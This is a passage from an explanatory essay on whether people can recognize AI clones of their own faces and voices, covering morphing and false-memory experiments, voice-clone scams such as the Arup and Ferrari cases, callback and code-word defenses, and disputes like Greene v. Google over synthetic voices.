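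This could matter for clones because image generators tend to produce smooth, average-looking faces. If Anna had to choose between a real photograph taken in harsh light and a clone with clearer skin, she might pick the clone as the better likeness. She would then be wrong about what she looks like, whereas a stranger who preferred the clone would only be finding it more attractive.

The effect probably has limits. One of Wu and colleagues' participants called an edited picture of herself "actually very beautiful" and liked its smile, but said another "doesn't look like me". The morphing studies also asked people to choose among versions of a face, not to decide whether a picture was real, and someone can prefer a flattering version while still noticing that it is synthetic.

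A study by White and colleagues suggests that people may not be good judges of their own photographs even when all of them are genuine. According to UNSW (2015), more than 130 students each took ten pictures of themselves from Facebook and ranked them from best to worst likeness. The researchers also recorded a one-minute webcam video and two still photographs of each student. Sixteen strangers watched the videos and ranked the same Facebook pictures. Another 73 people then took an online face-matching test and were about 7% less accurate with the pictures the students had chosen than with those the strangers had chosen.

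Part of the explanation is that people disagree widely about likeness. A second experiment in *Not looking yourself* (2016) found that combining several people's rankings gave better results than relying on one person's. But even a single stranger tended to choose a more useful picture than the person in it. White suggests that people's memories of their own faces interfere with their judgment of how they look now.

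The strangers also had the advantage of comparing the Facebook pictures with a video from the same session as the still photographs, which presumably served as the comparison pictures in the matching test. They could choose a photograph in which the student had the same haircut as on that day. The students were thinking of how they looked in general, and a friend asked the same question might have made similar choices. The experiment therefore shows that people choose poor pictures of themselves for checking identity, as on a passport, but not that they would fail to recognize themselves in a clone.

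### A mirror image that turns into someone else

Kasahara, Kumasaki and Shimizu (2024), in *Investigating the impact of motion visual synchrony on self face recognition*, looked for the point at which people stop recognizing their own faces. They first tried to reproduce each person's face with an image generator, StyleGAN2, but in early trials some people felt a subtle discomfort when they saw the results. The researchers concluded that the generator might not copy faces exactly, so they started every series of morphs from a real photograph.

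That discomfort is one of the few recorded reactions to an AI-made copy of one's own face. It suggests that people can sense small errors without being able to name them. But the researchers didn't report how many people felt it or check whether people felt the same about ordinary photographs of themselves.

In the first full experiment, the researchers analyzed the answers of 29 people in Japan. They blended each person's face with six other faces in steps of 10% and showed every blend five times in random order. Participants rated each blend on a scale from "self" to "other". On average, the ratings crossed the midpoint when the other face made up 44% of the blend. How much people liked their own faces made no reliable difference.

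This boundary can't be compared directly with the 35% that VoiceMorph found for voices, because VoiceMorph's blends started from a clone and these started from a photograph. The average boundary also varied with the other face, from about 36% for one to 52% for another, even though the researchers had adjusted all six faces to be equally far from the participant's by the generator's measure. As with speaker embeddings, a model's measure of similarity was a poor guide to what people perceived.

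In the second experiment, participants watched their face move on a screen that worked like a mirror, turning their heads slightly every two seconds. They saw their own face for 20 seconds, and then it changed by 1% per second into somebody else's. They pressed a key when it looked more like the other person than like them. In other trials, the other person's face changed into theirs. The screen showed only the face, in black and white, so that participants couldn't use hair as a clue.

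The face on the screen either followed the participant's movements about a quarter of a second late, followed them with a delay that varied randomly up to two and a half seconds, or stayed still. The 31 people whose results were analyzed stopped recognizing themselves at a smaller share of the other face when the face moved than when it was still. The length of the delay made no reliable difference to that share, although people felt far more in control of the face that moved with them.

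The result for timing contrasts with the "rubber voice" experiments, in which some people partly accepted a stranger's voice as their own because its timing matched their speech. Kasahara and colleagues suggest that recognizing a face and feeling that one controls it may be separate processes. The task may also have contributed, because participants were watching for the moment when the face stopped being theirs and so had good reason to concentrate on its features. The women in the original rubber voice experiment had no such instruction.

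It is less clear why movement made people stricter. Movement itself may help identify a face, but as the researchers acknowledge, turning the head also shows the face from more angles. The animation software, which apparently was not used on the still pictures, might also have made the faces less accurate. If so, the moving face would have looked less like the participant from the start, and a smaller share of the stranger's face would have been enough for people to reject it as their own. The researchers could have checked this by asking people to rate an animated version of their own face with nothing mixed in.

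The direction of the change also mattered. The published statistics suggest that people kept seeing whichever face came first, so they recognized themselves for longer when the series began with their own face. Gradual changes to one's appearance may therefore be easier to accept than sudden ones, but reaction time would shift the results the same way. A two-second delay in pressing the key would have raised the boundary by two percentage points in one direction and lowered it by two in the other.

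### Remembering something that never happened

People can sometimes reject a picture of themselves as fake without examining the face. If a clone shows Anna in a red coat at a stadium, she may know that she has never owned such a coat or been to that stadium, which even her closest friends might not know. But this advantage depends on her memory, and pictures can change what people remember.

In *A picture is worth a thousand lies* (2002), Wade, Garry and colleagues showed 20 adults childhood photographs of themselves, supplied by their families. The researchers had faked one photograph by inserting a real childhood picture of the participant into the basket of a hot-air balloon. The families had confirmed that the participant had never been in a hot-air balloon. Over three interviews, the researchers asked participants to remember the events in the photographs and led them through exercises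 in imagining those events. By the end, ten of the 20 had reported at least a partial memory of the balloon ride.

These people correctly recognized themselves as the child in the basket, but they mistakenly believed that the photograph was authentic and that the ride had happened. Recognizing themselves may have made the picture more convincing, although the experiment didn't test this.

The false memories had other causes besides the photograph. Participants believed that the pictures came from their families, they were unlikely to remember everything they had done as small children, and the interviewers repeatedly encouraged them to try. *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words* (2005) later found that a short written account of the balloon ride produced more false memories than the doctored photograph did.

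Accepting that an event took place is different from remembering it, and Wade and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers should count the two separately. They cite a study in which people described their false memories of an invented childhood episode, but not their false beliefs about it, as similar to real memories. Someone may conclude from the balloon picture that they must have gone up, for example, without recalling details such as the cold wind.

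Childhood memories are an easy target for suggestion because the events are so distant. In *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, Nash and Wade (2008) tested suggestion about a much more recent event. Participants completed a gambling task on a computer, and when they returned later the same day, the researchers falsely accused them of cheating. Some participants were only told that a video of the cheating existed, while others saw a doctored one. Those who saw the video were more likely to confess without resistance and to come to believe that they had cheated.

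A video could be persuasive here because the act was minor, and most people can imagine making a wrong move in a dull computer task without noticing. They would presumably be harder to convince that they had committed a serious crime that morning, however good the video was.

In *Digitally manipulating memory*, Nash, Wade and Lindsay had people watch and copy simple actions. The participants later saw doctored videos suggesting that they had performed extra actions, and imagined performing some of them. Both the videos and the imagining could distort what people believed and remembered about their own behavior. This makes it harder to attribute the balloon memories to the pictures alone, because participants in the balloon study had also imagined the ride.

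Fake footage can also mislead people about what they have seen others do. The University of Warwick describes an experiment in which 60 people performed a gambling task beside a member of the research team. Almost half of those who saw doctored footage of the session were prepared to believe it over what they had seen. People may be harder to mislead about their own actions than about a neighbor's, but the two experiments used different procedures, so comparing them can't settle the question.

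In these experiments, the researchers edited the pictures and videos themselves. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested whether AI editing has a similar effect. They showed 200 Americans 24 pictures in two minutes, had them play Pac-Man for two more, and then showed them a second set labelled "AI-enhanced". One group saw the same pictures again. The other groups saw edited pictures, short AI-generated videos of the originals, or videos of the edited pictures. The edits changed details in 12 of the pictures, such as a bride's expression or the presence of soldiers. Everyone then answered questions about the original pictures.

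People who saw the originals twice answered an average of 2.3 of the 12 questions about these details incorrectly. Those who saw videos of unedited pictures got 2.8 wrong, which is not reliably more. The average was 3.8 for people who saw edited pictures and 4.6 for people who saw videos of edited pictures. People who saw the videos of edited pictures were also more confident in their false memories.

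None of the pictures showed the participants or anything they had done. The participants had seen each original for about five seconds, and some may have confused the two versions. Someone remembering their own wedding has much more information to rely on than someone remembering a picture of a stranger's wedding, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often an edited photograph would change a memory of one's own life. The label also did not list which details had changed, and a clearer one might have prevented some errors.

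In Wu and colleagues' study, eight of the 12 participants worried that AI edits could change their own memories. One had swapped hats with a friend on a trip. A photograph showed her in the friend's hat, and she asked the software to replace it with her own. She said the result looked so real that she might forget the swap in a few years if she kept the picture on her phone. She would recognize her face and her hat in it, but neither would remind her of the swap. Nobody has followed the participants to see whether they forget what was edited.

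## A relative on the phone, colleagues on a video call

Someone who sees a fake picture of themselves can sometimes reject it because they remember that the event never happened. A mother who hears what sounds like her daughter crying on the phone has no such memory to check it against. She has to decide what to do while the caller is still talking, and it may not occur to her that the voice could be a clone.

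### Seven pairs of relatives and friends

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a study presented at the New Security Paradigms Workshop, tried to reproduce such calls. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair volunteered to have their voice cloned. The other received a simulated scam call that appeared to come from a number they trusted, in which the cloned voice made a request.

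The researchers report that the familiar voice and trusted number together were highly persuasive, and that recipients went along with the scammer's request. By this account, recipients mainly noticed who seemed to be calling. Recipients and voice owners both thought the scam would work best in a family emergency, such as a car accident or a grandchild's arrest. The only immediate defense they could think of was a hard-to-guess code word.

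The study can't show how often such a scam would succeed. With one recipient per pair, even seven successes out of seven would be statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%, and five out of seven with anything from 29% to 96%. The pairs were also volunteers, and the simulated calls put no one's savings at risk. The researchers were looking for common themes in people's experiences, which a small group can provide, rather than a success rate.

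The calls also combined a familiar voice with a trusted number, so the study can't show which mattered more. To find out, the researchers would have had to add calls in a stranger's voice from the friend's number and calls in the friend's cloned voice from an unknown number.

*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* describes a far larger experiment, but it measured what people said they would do. Each of 4,100 American adults heard or read one call, usually a scam, and answered questions about it. In the most effective scam, the caller used a cloned voice to pose as a sister in distress, and 36.1% of participants said they would or might comply. The published odds imply about 10% for a caller pretending to be from MasterCard.

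The voice did not belong to the participants' own sisters, so nobody could recognize it and nobody was afraid for a real person. A real call might therefore work better or worse. The story probably accounts for much of the result, since a human stranger asking for a donation did almost as well as the "sister", at 32.6%.

Participants correctly identified about 70% of the AI callers, but they recognized human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time. They suspected most callers of being AI and had little ability to tell the two apart. How persuasive they found a call mattered more to whether they said they would comply than whether they thought the caller was human. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the same people gave both answers, and anyone inclined to comply would naturally rate the call as persuasive.

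### Arup and Ferrari

The best-known company case is the fraud against the engineering firm Arup in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totaling $25.6 million, according to Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026). CNN reported at the time that, according to police, the employee had suspected a scam after receiving a message that mentioned a secret transaction from someone claiming to be the company's chief financial officer in Britain.

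The employee stopped being suspicious after a video conference with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. They looked and sounded like people the employee knew, but all of them were fake. The employee discovered the fraud only by checking with head office after making the payments.

Agreement among several colleagues is usually better evidence than one colleague's word, because they are unlikely all to be mistaken or lying. But this is true only if the colleagues are independent. On this call, the same fraudsters controlled every face on the screen, so the employee had one source of information that looked like several.

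A few months later, an executive at Ferrari avoided a similar fraud. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the executive had received messages from an unfamiliar number, seemingly sent by the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a confidential acquisition. In the phone call that followed, the voice convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation. The executive then asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

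Both recipients became suspicious. The Arup employee had doubts before the call but was reassured by the familiar faces and voices on it. The Ferrari executive instead tested the caller by asking about something that only the real Vigna was likely to know. The odd intonation may have prompted the question, but it would have been poor evidence alone, since a bad connection can also make a real person sound mechanical.

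The Ferrari executive had an unfamiliar number as a warning and only one voice to judge, while the Arup employee saw a group of apparent colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show that the executive was better at detecting a fake voice. Newspapers also tend to report huge losses and clever escapes. Nobody knows how many executives have asked a similar question and received a plausible guess, or how many employees have ignored a strange meeting invitation.

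### A mother in Florida

One of the better-documented family cases happened in Florida in July 2025. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) cites People magazine's report of it as an example of how attackers exploit trust. Sharon Brightwell got a call that appeared to come from her daughter's number and heard a crying voice that sounded like her daughter's. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. A man who claimed to be a lawyer then demanded $15,000 in cash for bail, and Brightwell gave it to a driver who came to her home.

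A second call demanded $30,000 more. Before Brightwell paid it, her family reached her real daughter, who was safe at work. Brightwell told a local television station that nobody could have convinced her the voice wasn't her daughter's, because she knew her daughter's cry.

The loss is well documented, but the use of a clone is less certain. The family believes the scammers copied the daughter's voice from online videos, which is plausible, but there seems to be no public recording of the call for experts to examine. Scammers impersonated relatives in trouble long before voice cloning, sometimes just by having a stranger sob on the phone. Crying changes a voice a great deal, and a frightened parent who expects to hear their child may mistake a stranger for them.

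This uncertainty makes such frauds hard to count. People in the United States reported more than 856,000 impostor scams in 2023, with losses of $2.7 billion, according to Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*. That total covers every kind of impostor, including people who posed as banks or officials without using AI. The consumer organization CHOICE reported that Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre had received fewer than five reports since 2022 in which it suspected a cloned voice or video. This is an early figure, and victims who never suspect a clone won't mention one.

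### Warnings that come too early

Participants in most listening tests know that some of the voices are fake, but Brightwell had no reason to ask whether the voice was fake. Few people in the robot experiment noticed even their own cloned voice before anyone mentioned cloning.

A general warning doesn't reliably protect people. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson told 186 people at a university that they would receive a scam call within three months, then called them using one of 27 scripts and still deceived a large fraction. These were ordinary scams by strangers, but the difficulty would be the same with a clone, because people have to remember the warning during the call and recognize that it applies.

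In 2024, scammers imitating the voice of the lawyer Jay Shooster almost persuaded his father to pay $30,000 in bail after a supposed drunk-driving accident, The Decoder reports. Shooster had specifically warned his family about voice clones. The warning may have helped a little, since the family stopped in time, but one case isn't enough to tell.

### Listening while doing something else

People often answer the phone while cooking, working or walking. Gohsen and colleagues tested whether distraction makes voice clones harder to detect. Their 30 participants first heard short samples of four television newsreaders, then judged real and cloned clips of the same voices. In one condition they only listened, and in the other they also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

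Participants were right 68% of the time when they only listened and 66% when they also watched the digits. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a drop of about five percentage points. Watching the digits was also easy, and it hardly resembles hearing that a daughter is in jail. Only 11 of the 30 participants found listening alone easier than doing both, and six found it harder.

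The same people later heard news clips while watching related footage that never showed the speaker, and their accuracy rose to 75%. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus may help some people concentrate. Practice is another possible reason, because everyone watched the videos last, after judging 48 clips. Accuracy had already risen slightly during the earlier tasks, from 65% to 68%, though chance could explain that. The researchers should have shown half of the participants the videos first. The result also doesn't show how well people would do on video calls like the one at Arup, where the footage itself showed fake colleagues.

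### Reasons to trust a voice

Scammers also give people reasons to trust a voice. Erscoi and Kinnunen tested three such influences on 47 Americans, who marked any part of a recording that sounded artificial. Half were told they were evaluating a promising new technology, and the other half that attackers were targeting a platform's users. Before each clip, people saw pleasant or unpleasant pictures, depending on their group. A random half of the clips carried the label "This originates from a verified source", whether or not the speech was real.

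None of the three reliably changed how much synthetic speech people marked overall, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. People also spent about half a minute less on labeled clips, so the label may have made them less careful, though their accuracy did not clearly drop.

The result probably understates the effect trust can have in a real call, because every participant was listening for synthetic speech, including those who had heard about the promising technology. Most people who see their daughter's name on a phone screen don't look for anything suspicious.

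Participants marked only 8.3% of the speech in fully synthetic clips, compared with 3.6% in real ones. The 8.3% may understate how often they noticed a problem, because they marked only the particular moments that sounded wrong, and one odd word is a small share of a clip. They also rated the synthetic clips lower for quality. Erscoi and Kinnunen suspect that a listener can feel that something is off and still comply, as one student did in the Zoom experiment.

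### Urgency

Urgency leaves less time to act on such a feeling. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, which publishes advice on online safety, says scammers describe a dire situation so that grandparents will rush to help. They also insist on secrecy, which keeps the victim from talking to someone who might recognize the scam.

There is less evidence that an urgent tone makes a voice sound more human, and it is mixed. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 people judged scam messages in calm and urgent versions. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent AI clips but for only two of the four calm ones. However, more people took the calm AI version for human than the urgent one in both the fake banking call (73% against 59%) and the prize message (55% against 45%).

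These listeners heard an actor or a machine sounding urgent, but they had no reason to hurry and could replay each clip. The voices also didn't imitate any particular person. A better experiment would put listeners under time pressure, since urgency probably does most of its harm by leaving people less time to check.

### The number and the line

Callers can also fake the number on the screen. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) made scam calls to 3,000 people at a university without warning them. A falsified caller ID significantly increased the number of people who gave away part of their Social Security number. The callers didn't clone the voice of anyone the recipients knew, so a plausible number can be persuasive without a familiar voice. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* and in the Florida case, recipients saw a plausible number and heard a familiar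 voice.

These experiments have focused less on phone audio. Traditional telephone lines carry only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, although many mobile calls now carry a wider range. People can recognize their friends from the narrower range, but it leaves out some of the high frequencies that might make a clone sound metallic. Listeners can also blame dropouts and compression for anything strange. A phone line may therefore interfere more with judging whether a voice is real than with judging whose it is.

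This is an inference from how phones work, and the recent experiments didn't test it. Gohsen and colleagues played uncompressed clips through a laptop's speakers. Erscoi and Kinnunen added background noise but did not imitate a phone line. Researchers could easily test it by playing the same clips with and without phone compression.

### Training people to listen

People who miss the differences between real voices and clones might learn to hear them. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested this with 30 Mandarin speakers in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026). Participants judged 297 sentences, listened to about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged 297 new sentences. None of them knew the three people whose voices they heard. The researchers had made some clones from short samples and better ones by training the cloning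 model further on a recorded story.

The average d′ for telling human speech from both kinds of clone rose from 0.38 to 0.54. A listener with no bias toward either answer would go from about 58% correct to about 61%. For the better clones alone, d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.34. None of the improvements was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

The participants' brain responses did change. Yang and colleagues used scalp electrodes to measure how the brain's electrical activity followed the rise and fall in the loudness of speech. Before training, they found no reliable difference between responses to human speech and the two kinds of clone. Afterward, they found differences about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds after changes in the sound. The participants' brains had apparently begun to register something that they couldn't yet use in their answers.

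The labels may not have caused this change. Every participant had the training, so simply hearing hundreds of sentences might have had the same effect. A second group that heard the stories without labels would have tested this. The researchers concluded that the behavioral results showed no improvement, but all the averages rose and the overall change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The training may have helped slightly, though not enough to protect anyone's savings.

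The training did clearly affect response bias. Yang and colleagues report that people became more inclined to answer "AI", perhaps because two-thirds of the training stories were synthetic. Outside the laboratory, almost every call from a relative is real, so someone who learns to be more suspicious without learning to hear the difference will mostly end up doubting real relatives.

Longer training with feedback, or training on one person's voice, might work better. Friends and relatives already have some advantage in noticing details of a familiar voice. But a course that teaches the flaws of today's clones may be useless once the software improves.

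### Calling back and agreeing on a word

Hanging up and calling the person on a number already saved in one's phone works however good the clone is, because it doesn't require judging by ear whether the voice is real. If Anna's mother gets a desperate call in Anna's voice, she can hang up, call Anna's saved number and ask whether she is in trouble.

*Whose voice is it anyway?* (Carlon, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking through another channel. In both the company and family cases, a simple check exposed the fraud as soon as someone made it, so timing mattered. The Arup employee contacted head office after the money had gone. Brightwell's family reached her daughter after the first payment but before the second.

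A falsified caller ID makes an incoming call look as if it came from Anna's phone, but dialing Anna's saved number will normally reach Anna. Replying to a message or dialing a number the caller supplies doesn't give this protection. If Anna doesn't answer, her mother would need to call someone else, such as a housemate or colleague. A demand for secrecy would prevent that, so it is a good reason to hang up.

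Code words are useful when calling back is impossible. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises families to agree on a word in advance and ask for it whenever they get an urgent call. Trend Micro suggests agreeing on it aloud, since a scammer who has read the family's messages could find a written one.

A family code word that nobody has posted or used elsewhere would be very hard to guess, but it doesn't help someone who never thinks to ask for it. A daughter who really has had an accident might forget the word, leaving her mother to decide whether to refuse help to a frightened person who sounds exactly like her daughter. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* recommended code words, but the study did not test them. Experiments could measure how many families still remember their word after six months and how many use it during an unexpected call.

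The Ferrari executive's question worked like a code word, although the two people had not agreed on one beforehand. Its answer came from a recent private conversation, so a stranger was unlikely to know it. A question about Anna's dog or school would be much weaker, because the answer may be on her social media pages. A question about a private conversation can also fail when the caller is real, since Anna may not remember which film she recommended last week.

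Families and companies can rely less on quick thinking if they decide in advance which requests always require a check. A company could forbid large payments based on a call alone, however senior the caller seems. A family could agree always to call back before sending money. The request itself then triggers the check, so the recipient knows to make it even when the voice is perfect.

Automated checks may also interrupt a call that the recipient would have trusted. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings before scam calls on real phones and found that users, including blind users, heeded them. But a phone can play such a warning only if some system has already flagged the call as suspicious, and that system may not flag a call that appears to come from a daughter's number.

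## Court disputes over whose voice it is

Calling a relative back can settle whether they really asked for money, but a person's word can't settle a lawsuit when the other side disputes it. Synthetic voices have led some people to claim that a synthetic voice is theirs, and others to deny that they spoke the words in a recording that has their voice.

### David Greene and the podcast host

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news program on the American public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In the fall of 2024, a former colleague emailed to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. The company's NotebookLM tool turns documents into podcasts with two synthetic hosts, and the colleague thought the male host sounded very much like Greene.

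Greene was "completely freaked out" when he listened, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026). He recognized the cadence, the intonation, and the "uhhs" and "likes" that he had worked for years to cut down. His wife looked astonished when he played it to her, and friends, relatives and co-workers wrote to ask him the same question the colleague had. Google calls his allegations baseless and says the male host's voice is based on that of a professional actor it hired.

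Greene is probably a better judge of his own voice than most people. He has heard recordings of himself throughout his career, so the missing bone-conducted sound should bother him less. But before he listened, a colleague told him what he would hear. If he told his wife why he was playing the clip, her judgment wasn't independent either.

Mike Pesca, a podcast host who used to work with Greene at NPR, is a more useful witness because he says he thought of Greene the first time he heard the tool. A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, also wrote in 2024 that one voice sounded "eerily" like Greene. Other listeners online instead named the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*.

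The messages can't show how common Greene's name was among these guesses. Millions of people have used NotebookLM, so even if only one listener in a thousand thought of Greene, that would be thousands of people, some of whom would know his email address. Listeners who thought of Laporte had no reason to write to Greene. A survey could measure how often people name Greene by playing the voice and other men's voices to regular NPR listeners and asking whom each voice reminded them of, without suggesting names.

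### A score of 53% to 60%

The complaint *Greene v. Google* (Boies Schiller Flexner, 2026) also describes a forensic test by an unnamed company that looks for voice clones online. The company compared recordings of Greene with the NotebookLM host's voice and reported 53% to 60% confidence that Google had used his voice to train its software. The company uses a scale from −100% to 100% and considers anything above 50% "relatively high".

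These percentages are similarity scores, not probabilities. An exhibit attached to the complaint reports the results from four speaker-recognition models as cosine similarities between 0.53 and 0.61. Each model turns a voice into a speaker embedding, and cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

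To interpret a score of 0.6, one needs to know how often two different people score that high. The company compared the synthetic host with other NPR presenters, and most scores were close to zero. The highest, apparently for A. Martínez, was 0.35. Martínez and Greene scored 0.34 when compared with each other, so Greene resembles the synthetic host much more than he resembles Martínez.

But the company seems to have compared only four other men with the male host. Even if one in ten male broadcasters would score above 0.53, there would be a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of the four did. People had also picked Greene out because he sounded like the host, so a high score was likely whether Google had copied his voice or hired an actor who happened to sound like him.

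The company also concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice. The score can't support this, because a model trained on a similar-sounding actor could produce the same result. The obvious test is to compare the host with recordings of the actor, and the actor with Greene. Google's explanation would be more convincing if the host were much closer to the actor, and less convincing if it were closer to Greene.

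### What Greene has to prove

Greene may not need to show that Google used his recordings. The main precedent is a 1988 case in which Ford hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in a commercial, listeners took the voice for Midler's, and she successfully sued. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told the newspaper that Greene doesn't have to prove that Google trained on his voice or that the two voices are identical. He said Greene would have to show that enough listeners assume the voice is his to affect his reputation or his chances of earning money from his voice.

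Vondran (2026) notes in a law-firm blog post, *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*, that one of the California laws Greene relies on generally requires that a company *knowingly* used someone's voice. If Google chose an actor for his warm, conversational delivery and nobody there thought of Greene, Greene could lose that claim even if many listeners recognized him. Emails in which developers mentioned Greene by name would help him far more than a higher similarity score.

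Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, says a jury might hear only "an archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery". Many public radio hosts speak in a similar way, and Greene learned from an NPR colleague to sound as if he were talking to a friend. The other presenters' low scores are weak evidence against this explanation, but speaker embeddings are designed to leave out much of what people mean by a "radio voice", such as where a host pauses or laughs.

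So far, the courts have decided only procedural questions. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copying recordings, which copyright law governs. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent the case back to state court in July. He reasoned that Greene was complaining about the voice the product produced, regardless of which recordings went into it, and that a voice cannot be copyrighted. He called the claims "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

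In October, a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that a lawsuit should fail even if everything in the complaint is true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Greene, the former NPR host, can therefore continue his lawsuit, but no court has yet decided whether the AI voice is his or even whether it sounds like him.

### Two actors with a record of the job

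The lawsuit by voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage against the AI company Lovo also began when they recognized a voice. They found their voices in YouTube videos and podcasts, according to the law firm Offit Kurman. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the couple were in their car listening to a podcast about AI when a chatbot began answering questions in Lehrman's voice.

Unlike Greene, the actors can point to how Lovo got their voices. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) explains that people who later turned out to be Lovo employees hired them through the freelancing site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. The actors believed they were making recordings for limited research purposes. Their dispute with Lovo is therefore mainly about what they agreed to and what the law protects, and much less about whether the voices are theirs.

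Lovo has less room than Google to argue that any resemblance is a coincidence. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025) notes that the company advertised its cloning service by emphasizing how similar its clones were to the originals. Lovo instead asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit on legal grounds. In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken let the actors proceed with claims for breach of contract and for violations of New York's consumer protection law and its right of publicity, which limits commercial use of a person's identity. He dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, but allowed the actors to rewrite the copyright claims about AI training, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025).

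That ruling didn't establish that Lovo had done what the actors allege, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true. But unlike Greene's evidence, the actors' evidence doesn't rest only on recognizing a voice. Hearing a familiar voice in the car gave them a reason to investigate, and they then found a connection to Lovo through the Fiverr jobs.

### The principal who denied a recording

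In January 2024, a recording spread through the community around Pikesville High School in Maryland. In it, the principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Eiswert denied making them, and his union suggested that the recording was AI-generated, but people who knew his voice believed it was genuine. He went on leave, and police guarded his home because of threats to him and his family. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on identifying speakers, recounts the case.

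Police arrested the school's athletic director that April. The Associated Press reported that, according to court records, one forensic expert had found traces of AI-generated content and later human editing, including background noise added for realism. A second expert concluded that somebody had spliced several recordings together. Police had also traced the email account that first sent the clip. In 2025, the athletic director was sentenced to four months in jail after entering an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but doesn't admit guilt.

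The listeners reasonably identified the voice as Eiswert's, since someone had made the recording to sound like him. Their mistake was to assume that he had said the words. Knowing him better might not have helped, unless they also knew that he would never say such things.

Eiswert knew he had never made the remarks, so he didn't need to listen for flaws in the recording. His denial was true, but it was weak evidence to the public because nobody else could check his memory and a guilty principal would also have denied the remarks.

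People can also use the existence of clones to avoid answering for genuine recordings. In 2023, during a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers wouldn't confirm that Elon Musk had made certain recorded statements about the company's driver-assistance software. They argued that public figures like Musk are often the subject of deepfakes. According to Reuters, the judge called this argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made the statements. Tesla had pointed out that the recordings could be fake, which is true of almost any recording, but hadn't shown that any of them were. As people trust genuine speech less, juries may find such arguments more persuasive.

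### Similar voices and helpful hints

Greene's friends and Eiswert's colleagues may have been honest but unreliable witnesses, partly because some people sound very alike. In 2024, the actress Scarlett Johansson said that her closest friends couldn't tell her voice from "Sky", a voice OpenAI had given ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another actress, and The Washington Post reported that documents it had seen showed the company hired that actress months before it approached Johansson.

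NPR asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of Johansson and about 600 other actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others were. The remaining 2%, about a dozen actresses, were at least as similar, and in some models, Anne Hathaway's voice was closer than Johansson's. Greene's forensic report would be much more informative with a comparison group of that size.

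Listeners' expectations are another problem. OpenAI's chief executive posted the word "her" when the company demonstrated its new voice features, which many people took as a reference to the film in which Johansson voices an AI assistant. People who made that connection would have expected Sky to sound like her. In Pikesville, people likewise heard the recording with Eiswert's name attached, so most could accept that he was the speaker unless something in the recording ruled him out.

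Listeners may also tend to mistake two speakers for one. The Psychonomic Society's *Deepfake, earwitnesses, and discrimination* describes an experiment where younger and older adults heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They were biased toward answering "same" for pairs of women and pairs of young speakers. The voices were unfamiliar, so the result may not apply to friends' voices. In court, this is the more dangerous bias because it could lead a witness to identify the wrong person.

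Listeners who know the speaker make fewer mistakes, but how many depends a lot on how much they hear. The phonetician Peter Ladefoged tested himself on the voices of people he knew and published the results with Jenny Ladefoged in 1980. He identified 31% of them from the word "hello", 66% from a sentence and 83% from about 30 seconds of speech. He didn't recognize his mother from the word or the sentence. One expert's results can't give a general error rate, and he had to name each speaker from everyone he knew, which is harder than confirming a suggested name. The partners in Kanber's experiments did much better with half-second sounds, but they had only three voices to choose from.

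### How much a match is worth

Forensic examiners have a way of stating how much a resemblance should count. They compare two explanations, such as "Anna made this recording" and "some other woman made it", and ask how probable the evidence would be under each one. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the same person spoke) ÷ P(evidence if someone else spoke)

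Suppose Anna's football club receives a recording in which she seems to insult a player. An examiner compares it with recordings that she agrees are hers. In tests on similar material, 80% of pairs of recordings from the same woman were about this similar, compared with 2% of pairs from different women of Anna's age and accent. (These numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.02, or 40, so the resemblance is 40 times as probable if Anna was speaking than if another woman of her age and accent was.

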